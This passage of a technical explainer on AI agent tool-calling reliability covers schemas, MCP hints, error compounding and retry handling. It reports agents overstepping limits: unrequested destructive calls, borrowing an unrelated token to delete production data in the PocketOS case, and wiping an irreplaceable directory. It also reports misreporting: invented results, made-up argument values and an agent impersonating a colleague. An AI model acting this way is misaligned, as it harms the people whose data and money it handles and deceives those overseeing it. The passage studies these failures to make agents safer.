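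- The model wrote the query itself.
- The model filled in a JSON form with five query types and a few other fixed options, and an ordinary program turned the form into a query.
- The model called five analysis tools in a loop, for up to ten steps.

Four open models attempted 20 tasks three times each. The table shows how often the result was correct.

| Model | Wrote the query | Filled in the form | Used tools freely |
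|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | Excluded |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

Narasimhan excluded the larger Llama model's tool runs because 36 of the 60 failed for technical reasons. With the larger Qwen model, free tool use took eight times as many tokens on average as the form, and 32 seconds per task instead of under five. It solved no task that the form did not. The small models gained little from the form because they often filled it in wrongly. Only 65% of the small Qwen model's attempts and 53% of the small Llama model's led to a query that ran.

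The design somewhat favours the form. Narasimhan wrote both the tasks and the program that converts the forms, and the program covers every task. With free tool use, models also had to give a final answer that matched the expected one as text, and a looser comparison raises the larger Qwen model's score from 25% to 35%. The models date from 2024, and current ones work much better in loops, so the gap probably wouldn't be the same size for them.

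The explanation for the gap may still hold. Choosing among five query types leaves less room for error than writing in an obscure language, provided someone has worked out the likely questions beforehand. The same explanation would also account for why scripts do so well in the other studies, since models are trained on enormous amounts of Python.

### How one call goes wrong

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail, including several that classify errors in single calls. In the invoicing run, the common errors would look like this.

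| Error | Example | Does a schema catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Issuing a new invoice when the user wanted a correction | No, because both calls are valid |
| Invented name | Calling `refund_invoice`, which doesn't exist | The host catches it, because it has nothing to run |
| Missing argument | Leaving out the currency | Yes, if the schema marks the field as required |
| Mistyped argument | Giving the amount as "twelve hundred" | Yes, if the schema asks for a number |
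| Wrong argument | Giving Boyd's customer number instead of Ames's | No, because Boyd's number is also valid |
| Needless repetition | Invoicing Ames twice | No, because each call is valid by itself |
| Misread result | Reporting a queued invoice as sent | No, though a schema for results makes the status easier to find |

A model is especially likely to choose the wrong tool when the right one is missing. Kovalenko and Redchych studied simulated conversations that began without a function the task needed. Across 200 of them, the model Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 unrequested destructive calls, a category that includes deleting data, sending messages and moving money. An assistant with no tool for correcting an invoice might likewise issue a second one.

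Required fields can also lead models to invent values. Albayaydh and colleagues describe experiments in which models that lacked a necessary value tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking. If the schema requires a due date and nobody has given one, the host may receive a request that passes the check because the model invented a date.

Models vary widely in how often they repeat calls needlessly. In 200 ordinary conversations, Kovalenko and Redchych counted 71 duplicate writes by Falcon3-7B, a small open model, and none by Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Both Claude models made over 400 reads that the reference solutions didn't need. Extra reads don't change the accounts, but they cost money. Across the models that made any calls, unnecessary steps used between 2% and 28% of the input tokens.

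A customer number can fit the schema and still be wrong, because a schema describes one request in isolation. The host or server has to check the request against what the user asked for, what the accounts contain and what the assistant did earlier.

### What schemas and validation messages change

The validator in *Gecko* (2026) checks each call against a schema using a fixed list of rules. It confirms that the call includes every required field and no undefined ones. It then checks each value's type, numeric limits, length and pattern and, if the schema lists the allowed values, whether the value is one of them. If a check fails, the model gets an error message.

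Sigdel and Baral isolated the effect of schemas in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (March 2026). They gave a model software faults to diagnose with tools for searching logs, reading files and running tests. One version described the tools in prose, a second used schemas, and a third added detailed error messages to the same schemas, naming the faulty field when a call was invalid. All three versions contained the same information. The model had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps per run, and the researchers scored 276 runs on eight tasks.

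| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If no call appears in two rows, bad calls total 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas. The schemas mostly replaced malformed calls with well-formed but useless ones, and the detailed messages had no effect on the averages. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the only model tested was Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is tiny and couldn't solve any of the tasks. A model that understood the task might make much better use of a message naming the faulty field.

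Larger models show a similar gap between valid and correct calls. Many providers can now enforce a schema while the model writes by blocking any token that would break it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this raised the share of valid calls from Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement didn't change their accuracy.

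In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) asked four open models to turn 300 restaurant orders into structured requests. With the schema enforced, every request was valid. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% exactly right, about the same as without enforcement. The weakest, Gemma-2-2B, got 2.0% right, and in 41.7% of cases it accepted an order the restaurant should not have carried out, such as satay noodles for someone allergic to peanuts.

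One customer wanted two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and a model ordered avocado in both. The order still passed the schema because the quantity was an integer and avocado was on the menu. Li's scoring is strict, and GPT-OSS accepted none of the dangerous orders when the schema was enforced. Even so, if a restaurant assumed that every valid order was correct, about one in five of the orders it sent out would be wrong.

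### Scores on function-calling benchmarks

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* introduced a benchmark that researchers often use to compare models. Its single-turn tests give a model one request and compare the structure of its call with a reference answer. In the multi-turn tests, the model handles several requests using simulated services, such as a file system or a travel agency. The scoring program checks the state of those services and whether the model obtained the necessary results.

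Albayaydh and colleagues report substantial, credible progress in single-turn tool selection, but find that performance falls sharply when a model has to keep track of earlier turns. In November 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych ran 800 multi-turn conversations per model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 64.9%, Haiku 5.5 completed 49.1%, and Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a far smaller model specialised for function calling, completed 70.1%.

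The official scoring ignores extra calls if the services end up in the right state, so Kovalenko and Redchych also counted a conversation as failed if it included an unrequested destructive call or a duplicate write. Under this stricter rule, Sonnet fell to 59.1% and Haiku to 43.9%, but Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell to 53.6% and lost its lead. The stricter score is more useful to a company choosing a model to issue invoices.

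Neither score measures the best models available, because Kovalenko and Redchych had a $100 budget for commercial models, which ruled out Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The official tests also penalise caution. The simulated user never answers questions, and a model that stops to ask one fails the turn if the reference solution includes a call.

### The four MCP hints

A tool's schema describes its inputs and, optionally, its results, but not its effects on the world. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines four true-or-false hints about these effects, which MCP servers can include in a tool's annotations.

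| Hint | Meaning if true | What hosts should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, such as websites | True |

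A host can use these labels to decide when to ask a person for confirmation, whether to repeat a failed call, and how much to trust the result. The defaults are deliberately cautious, so an unlabelled tool counts as one that may destroy data, do more damage if called again, and return text from strangers.

Every default is the cautious answer, so a hint can only make a host less careful. According to the Model Context Protocol, a dishonest server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and delete the user's files anyway. A host that ignores hints from untrusted servers loses some convenience but no safety. Honest developers also make mistakes, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions don't match their code.

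The word "destructive" is also easy to misunderstand. Sending an email adds a message and overwrites nothing, so a server can correctly set `destructiveHint` to false on `send_email`, even though nobody can recall the email. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the same hint as marking irreversible actions. A host built on that definition would treat the call as reversible.

Many servers leave the hints out. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers, and 195 ran. None of their 2,766 tools had a fatally malformed schema, but 58.8% had no hints. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on servers reachable over the internet and found that 26.0% had no hints. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools examined and included hints on all of its own, while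 47.2% of the remaining tools had none.

Models seem to ignore the hints when not told to use them. Kovalenko and Redchych added accurate hints to the tool descriptions and tested eight models. No model's accuracy changed measurably, and unrequested destructive calls fell for three models and rose for five. The hints are therefore useful mainly to the host's own code, and mainly when the company runs the server or has good reason to trust whoever does.

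### Rewriting `update_invoice`

Suppose the accounting system offers a tool called `update_invoice(id, data)` with the description "Updates an invoice". Its schema requires `id` to be a string and `data` to be an object, with any contents. The assistant wants to raise Ames's invoice from 1,000 to 1,200 euros, so it sends `{"amount": 1200}`. If the server reads amounts in cents, Ames now owes 12 euros. The server might ignore a misspelled field, and a status of "canceled" might not match its "cancelled". The model also can't tell from the description whether Ames will get an email.

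A developer could replace it with several narrower tools, such as `cancel_invoice`, `set_due_date` and this one:

```
{
  "name": "correct_invoice_amount",
  "description": "Replaces the amount of an unpaid invoice and emails the customer a corrected copy, which nobody can recall. Changes nothing else. The server refuses the call if the customer or old amount does not match its records, or if the two amounts are equal.",
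  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^inv_[0-9a-z]{6}$"},
      "customer": {"type": "string", "enum": ["Ames", "Boyd", "Cole"]},
      "old_amount_eur_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
      "new_amount_eur_cents": {
        "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500000
      },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
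        "enum": ["wrong_hours", "wrong_rate", "not_stated"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "customer", "old_amount_eur_cents",
                 "new_amount_eur_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The schema now rejects missing fields, misspelled fields, unknown customers, fractions of a cent and amounts above 5,000 euros. The `enum` entries are closed lists, so the model can't invent a reason code. If the user hasn't explained the change, the model can truthfully choose `not_stated`. A company with thousands of customers would have to drop the list of names and rely on the server's lookup.

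Putting the unit in the field's name makes the assistant less likely to confuse euros with cents, but if it does, 1200 is still a valid number of cents. The server can catch that mistake by comparing the old amount with its own record. If the assistant gives both amounts in euros, it sends 1000 as the old amount, and the server refuses the call because it has 100000 on record. The server checks the customer's name in the same way, so it also refuses a call that has Boyd's invoice number but the name "Ames". A schema can't express either comparison, so the developer has to write them into the server.

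The old amount also makes it harmless to repeat the call immediately. After the first call, the invoice is 1,200 euros, so the old amount in a second identical call no longer matches and the server doesn't send another email. `idempotentHint` can therefore be true.

Some mistakes remain. If the assistant misunderstands the request and thinks Boyd's invoice needs correcting, it will supply Boyd's number, name and old amount, which will all match. It can also get the new amount wrong by 100 euros without breaking any rule. The host could compare the new amount with the hours in `get_unbilled_work`, but that helps only if those hours are correct.

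The narrower tools have drawbacks too. The assistant can no longer change an invoice's delivery address unless someone builds a tool for it, and every new tool adds a description for the model to read and another chance to pick the wrong tool. Albayaydh and colleagues report that failure rates generally rise with the number and variety of tools. A developer might therefore split `update_invoice` only where the effects differ, with separate tools for changing an amount and cancelling an invoice, but a single tool for the internal notes customers don't see.

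## Estimating how small errors build up over many calls

A model that gets almost every call right can still fail at most long tasks, because one wrong call can spoil a run. The simplest estimate assumes that each step is right with probability p, regardless of what happened before it. The probability that all n steps are right is then p^n. If p is 0.99, the assistant completes its five-call invoicing run without a mistake 95% of the time, but the chance of a run without mistakes falls below one half at 69 steps.

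| Chance that a step is right | 5 steps all right | 50 steps all right | 500 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of finishing without an error. Long runs still need very reliable steps. For 99% of 50-step runs to have no errors, the success rate per step, p, has to be 0.99^(1/50), or about 99.98%, which allows about one wrong step in 5,000.

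This estimate is only a baseline, partly because it counts a run as spoiled even if the agent corrects the mistake two steps later. Suppose the agent or the host repairs four mistakes in five before anything depends on them. The effective error rate then drops from 1% to 0.2%, and the share of good 50-step runs rises from 61% to 90%. This kind of repair works for a malformed query but not for an invoice that Ames has already received.

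It's also easy to get n wrong by counting the calls an agent made instead of the calls the task needed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's length as the fewest actions that could complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. If an agent takes 50 because it keeps failing at one of them, the task's length is still eight. Likewise, if the log of the invoicing run shows 20 calls instead of five, the extra 15 may be a sign of trouble. The researchers deliberately lengthened tasks and collected more than 3,100 runs. As the tasks grew, planning mistakes and forgotten constraints came to dominate the failures, so p can fall as n rises.

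### Errors that come in clusters

Mistakes also tend to cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on three benchmarks, covering repairs to real software (565 runs), work at a command terminal (1,851) and analysis of biological data (102). In the software runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

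These figures depend on which runs the researchers sampled and what they counted as wrong. The software and terminal runs came from existing collections of benchmark attempts by many models, so their error rates may not match those of routine office work. A step counted as wrong only if it tried to change something, was a bad decision given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Steps that only read a file therefore never counted as wrong, which lowers the rates. But an agent that keeps building on a bad plan probably gets several wrong labels in a row, which strengthens the clustering. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and their agreement on the step was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers took the labels for later steps from the existing collections, then checked and standardised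 them.

A model with two states, "last step right" and "last step wrong", shows what clustering does to a run. Let a be the chance of a wrong step after a right one, b the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one, and w the share of steps that are wrong in the long run. Every wrong step follows either a right step or a wrong one, so:

```
w = a(1 − w) + bw
w = a / (1 + a − b) = 0.030 / 0.626 = 4.8%
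```

A run that starts well has a probability of (1 − a)^50 = 0.97^50, or 22%, of going 50 steps without an error. If 4.8% of steps were still wrong but the errors were independent, the probability would be 0.952^50, or 9%.

| Over 50 software steps | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no wrong step | 9% | 22% |
| Average number of wrong steps in the other runs | 2.6 | 3.0 |
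| Runs with eight or more wrong steps | 0.2% | 3% |

Calculating p^n from the average error rate per step therefore underestimates how often runs will be clean and how often they will be disastrous. The gap is wider for the terminal runs, where the model has 11% of steps wrong on average and 6.6% of 50-step runs clean. If the errors were independent, only 0.3% of those runs would be clean.

But perhaps wrong steps occur together because some tasks are simply hard, and not because one mistake causes another. In a hypothetical example, steps are independent within each run. One run in 20 is on a hard task, where the agent gets 60% of steps wrong, and it gets only 2% wrong in the others. Most wrong steps then come from the hard runs. Across all runs, a step after a wrong one is wrong 37.5% of the time, and a step after a right one is wrong 3.2% of the time. Those rates are close to the measured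 figures for software.

The remedy depends on the explanation. If the first mistake causes the later ones, a host can prevent most of the damage by catching it and returning the run to its last good step. If the mistakes happen because the task is hard, retrying that step is just as likely to go wrong.

Both explanations probably hold to some extent. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to sort mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, as expected if errors spread, although a second model agreed only moderately well with the sorting. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough for recovery in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy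 that the agent would have followed again.

### What happens after the first mistake

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that had made a mistake still solved the task 30.5% of the time. The rate was 72% for software tasks and 19% for terminal tasks. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message exposed the problem, and a passing test confirmed the fix. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but they had less feedback on whether they had fixed it.

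The invoicing assistant is closer to the terminal agents, because the accounting software reports success even if the assistant bills Boyd for Ames's hours. The host can supply the missing feedback by comparing each invoice with the unbilled hours, but it should do this before the server issues the invoice, because afterwards it can only report the error.

A failing run often contains evidence that something is wrong before it fails. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Anthropic's Claude annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so we can't tell from it how often agents do act on such evidence. Still, the results suggest that a separate check of what the agent has already received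 could save many runs.

Such a check is hard to build from a general-purpose model. Rahman and colleagues asked six strong models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best found it in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the terminal runs. They then trained a much smaller model, Scout, which did better. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at the same task, success on a terminal benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method suits tasks where failed attempts have no lasting effects. The assistant could issue November's invoices five times and keep the best set only if it wrote to a copy of the accounts.

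Checking only the last step of a run would miss most failures, because that step looked correct by itself in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs.

### The dispute over failure rates within a run

How far a company can extrapolate from short trials to long tasks depends partly on whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a run goes on. Most of the dispute over this concerns data from METR, which records how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a person needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 59 minutes and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take them 15 minutes.

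Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent fails at a constant rate per minute that a task would take a human. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps. Each agent then has a half-life, so if it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Under this rule, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

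In January 2026, Hamilton fitted the more flexible Weibull curve to METR's data. In this curve, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/λ)^κ), so the failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord was persuaded by this result and gave up the constant-rate assumption the following month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

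The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. The table below assumes an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks. The last row uses the type of curve that METR fits, with a steepness roughly matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

| Curve | Longest task at 99% success | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9% |
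| Log-logistic (METR's type) | 36 seconds | 11% |

The data can't show whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is right. Hamilton found that each curve gave the better fit for seven models. He also warned that long tasks in this dataset tend to be difficult, so length and difficulty are hard to separate. Ord slightly favoured the Weibull curve but called the 99% task lengths "deeply uncertain".

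Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the problem is not only a shortage of data. Suppose there are two kinds of one-hour task, and an agent completes 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, for an average of 50%. If its failure rate is constant within each kind, it completes 81% and 1% of two-hour tasks, for an average of 41%. A single constant failure rate would give 25%. The agent only appears to become more reliable as a task goes on, because the tasks it has not yet failed are mostly easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. When Zhao simulated a constant failure rate within each task and let difficulty vary between tasks, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the fitted values for the leading models.

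Repeating each task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. In the example above, two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time (the average of 0.9² and 0.1²), which is also the success rate for one attempt at a two-hour task. If the failure rate fell during each task, double successes would be less common than success on a two-hour task, and if it rose, they would be more common. Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling rate. The estimates suggested a rising rate for all five leading models in the older data release, and for three of the five that Zhao could test in the newer one using separate batches of runs. But in the newer data, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

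Even this test assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked the assumption on a chain of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. When the chain had 24 steps, the model Qwen3-8B got them all right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them right in only 573. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The test covers only two open models and one artificial task without tools, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for working agents. But it shows that making a task longer can make its early steps harder, an effect that usually can't be seen in data on final outcomes.

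So no curve fitted to short tasks can be trusted to predict how the assistant will do on long ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs. Zhao suggests recording whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance. The company could check the assistant's run after it reads the unbilled work, after each invoice, and after the email.

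### When a failure becomes a harm

A failed run may do no damage. If the assistant misreads the accounts and stops with an error message, the company loses a few minutes. A wrong call causes harm only if it has a side effect and its credentials carry enough authority for the server to execute it.

The number of steps can be a poor guide to the number of chances to do harm. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two of them, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

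Successful runs can also do harm. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their audit, some of them in runs that the benchmarks scored as solved. All were unnecessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. The build succeeded, but the directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. A success rate doesn't include this kind of damage, so a company has to count it separately.

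Harmful errors that are rare per call can still happen often when a system makes many calls. Suppose a company runs an AI system 1,000 times a day, with 50 calls per run, and one call in 100,000 does harm. That is 50,000 calls a day, so the company can expect one harmful call every two days. Only one run in 2,000 would include a harmful call, so a trial of 500 runs would most likely find none.

If harmful calls clustered, with ten in each affected run, the average would be the same, but the company would see only one incident every 20 days. It might go two weeks without trouble and conclude that the system was safe.

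A rate of one harmful call in 100,000 could arise if 5% of calls were wrong, one in 50 of those attempted a damaging change, and the credentials permitted one in 100 of those attempts. Halving the model's error rate would lengthen the interval between harmful calls from two days to four, while credentials that permitted only one attempt in 1,000 would lengthen it to 20 days. These numbers are invented, but they show why reducing an agent's authority can prevent more harm than improving the model. The calculation assumes that the three rates stay independent, which fails if an agent responds to a refusal by looking for another credential.

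### The PocketOS deletion, link by link

An agent did exactly that on 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database). It was Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms, described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Cursor doesn't seem to have published one, so what is known of its part comes from Crane's description.

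| Link | What happened | What could have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong plan | While working in staging, a separate environment for testing, the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume | Asking the user first |
| A borrowed credential | It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file | Keeping the token where the agent could not read it |
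| Too much authority | PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions | A token that permitted only domain operations |
| A wrong target | The volume held the live production data | A check that the volume belonged to staging |
| Immediate deletion | The agent sent a `volumeDelete` request from the command line, and Railway's API carried it out at once | A delay, or a confirmation that the agent could not give itself |
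| No visible backup | The volume's backups disappeared along with it | A separate copy that the customer could restore |

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data was recoverable. Railway did eventually recover it, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed this.

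The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, that users could narrow a project token to one environment, and that PocketOS had a token for a whole account. He conceded that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. His reply answers only part of the complaint because, apart from logins for third-party apps, the levels he lists limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete that service's database.

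They also disagree about backups. Crane said Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and quoted its documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes them all. Abdelwahab said Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. The recovery supports Railway's claim that a copy survived, but for more than a day Crane couldn't use that copy and didn't know whether it existed.

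The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than either account. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* covers this reply under the heading "Confessing without understanding". A model can write a plausible confession from the record of what happened, whether or not the confession describes what led to the call. The rule the agent quoted was also about destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, and didn't mention databases. Crane sensibly concluded that written instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard.

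A token restricted to domain operations would have prevented the deletion, provided the agent found no other credential. A delay before deletion becomes permanent is the change that depends least on the agent or the customer. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48 hours for the API a week after the incident. With that delay, the agent could still have taken the database offline, but Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the loss, could have undone the deletion himself.

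## Handling calls that fail or whose outcome is unknown

The PocketOS deletion succeeded, but the agent should not have requested it. Other calls fail, and sometimes it is unclear whether a failed call took effect.

Suppose the company gives its assistant another tool, `create_charge`, which charges a customer's saved card. The assistant calls it to charge Ames 1,200 euros, but the host receives no reply and stops waiting after 30 seconds, which engineers call a timeout. The request may never have reached the payment service, the service may have charged Ames but the network lost the reply, or the service may still be working on the request. The host can't distinguish these cases. The assistant may therefore charge Ames twice if it repeats the call, or never charge Ames if it doesn't.

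### How many times a call runs

Lecture slides from the University of Washington define three guarantees by what the caller can conclude from a report of success or failure.

| Guarantee | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least once | The operation ran one or more times | It may have run, perhaps several times |
| At most once | It ran once | It may have run, but no more than once |
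| Exactly once | It ran once | The caller never gets a failure |

At-least-once execution is the easiest to build, because the caller resends the request until it gets a reply. The RPC system described in Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* works this way, so its procedures should be idempotent, meaning that running one several times has the same effect as running it once. Looking up a balance is idempotent, but charging a card is not, because a repeated request could charge the customer twice.

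At-most-once execution requires the server to keep a record of past calls. Birrell and Nelson's server kept a table of the last call number from each calling process and discarded any request whose number wasn't higher. It could delete an idle caller's entry after about five minutes, because resent copies were unlikely to arrive after that.

No system can guarantee exactly-once execution, because a server that fails permanently never replies. Engineers get close to it by combining at-least-once and at-most-once execution. The caller resends the request until it gets a reply, and the server discards duplicates.

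With Birrell and Nelson's table, a server could detect only the duplicate calls that their own software resent. If the program using that software made the same call again, the call got a new number and the server ran it. The same happens when an agent repeats a call, because the server receives each repeat as a new request. In MCP, each repeat has a new `id`.

### Four responses to an error

Most errors are easier to handle than a timeout because the right next step is clear. Web servers include a three-digit status code in each reply, which helps the host sort these errors.

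| What comes back | What it means for the charge | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 429, too many requests | The server turned the call away before running it | Wait, then repeat the same call |
| 400, with the name of a missing field | The server rejected the arguments | Correct them and call again |
| 401 or 403, no permission | The credentials don't allow it | Stop and tell the user |
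| A timeout, a dropped connection or 500, a server error | Ames may or may not have paid | Find out what happened |

People disagree about the last row. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) count a dropped connection as a temporary failure, after which the agent should repeat the call. Their software also puts timeouts and 500 errors in this group and adds a note that a retry "is expected to succeed". That is good advice for the read-only tools in their experiments but, as they point out, bad advice for a payment. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, treats the outcome of any 500 error as unknown.

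Some services return information that helps a host decide whether to retry a failed call. Stripe can include a header in its reply that indicates whether to retry, and Adyen, another payment company, marks errors that had no side effects. The host can act on these markers in ordinary code without calling the model.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two kinds of error, one for failed tools and one for malformed requests. A timeout fits neither because the host's own software raises it, and a draft of the MCP specification assigns it no standard code. The host's developer therefore chooses the message the model reads. When a payment request times out, "No reply after 30 seconds; the charge may have gone through" gives the model a chance to act sensibly, whereas "Charge failed" could be false.

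### Where the error message appears

Where the error message appears in the conversation also matters. The host labels each message as coming from the user, the model or a tool, and an error normally arrives as a tool result. In November 2026, Woo and colleagues reported how moving the error message affected 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Their first experiment used 60 invented scenarios with tools for looking up things like flights and parcels. When a temporary error appeared in the tool result, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. Adding a sentence that recommended a retry raised Qwen3-8B's retry rate only to 8%. When the researchers instead deleted the failed call from the conversation and put the error and the same sentence at the end of the user's request, all six models repeated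 the call every time.

Deleting the failed call had a drawback that was clearest in a second experiment. After an error that no retry could fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when the conversation was left unedited. It stopped in only 2% when the failed call was deleted and the note was added to the user's request, but in 100% when the failed call was kept and the same note followed it in a new user message. For the other models, the two arrangements performed about equally well on average, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the new message, so neither arrangement was best for every model.

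Woo and colleagues built the new-message version into the program that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark. They also gave a coding agent tasks that depended on a data service that refused access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new message and in seven without it. In five of the runs without it, the agent wrote a file of results that it must have invented.

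The program had to guess the kind of error from its wording, and it attached the right advice to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. A host that knew the kind of each error did 17 to 19 points better, even though it left the advice in the tool result. So a developer should probably label errors correctly by kind before experimenting with where to put them. The models tested were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be less sensitive to where an error appears. Copying an error into a user message also gives it the user's authority, which is dangerous if an attacker wrote the error.

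### Checking before repeating

When the outcome is unknown, the assistant can use a read-back, a read-only call that checks whether the earlier call took effect. For example, it could list Ames's charges and repeat the call only if the 1,200-euro charge is not listed.

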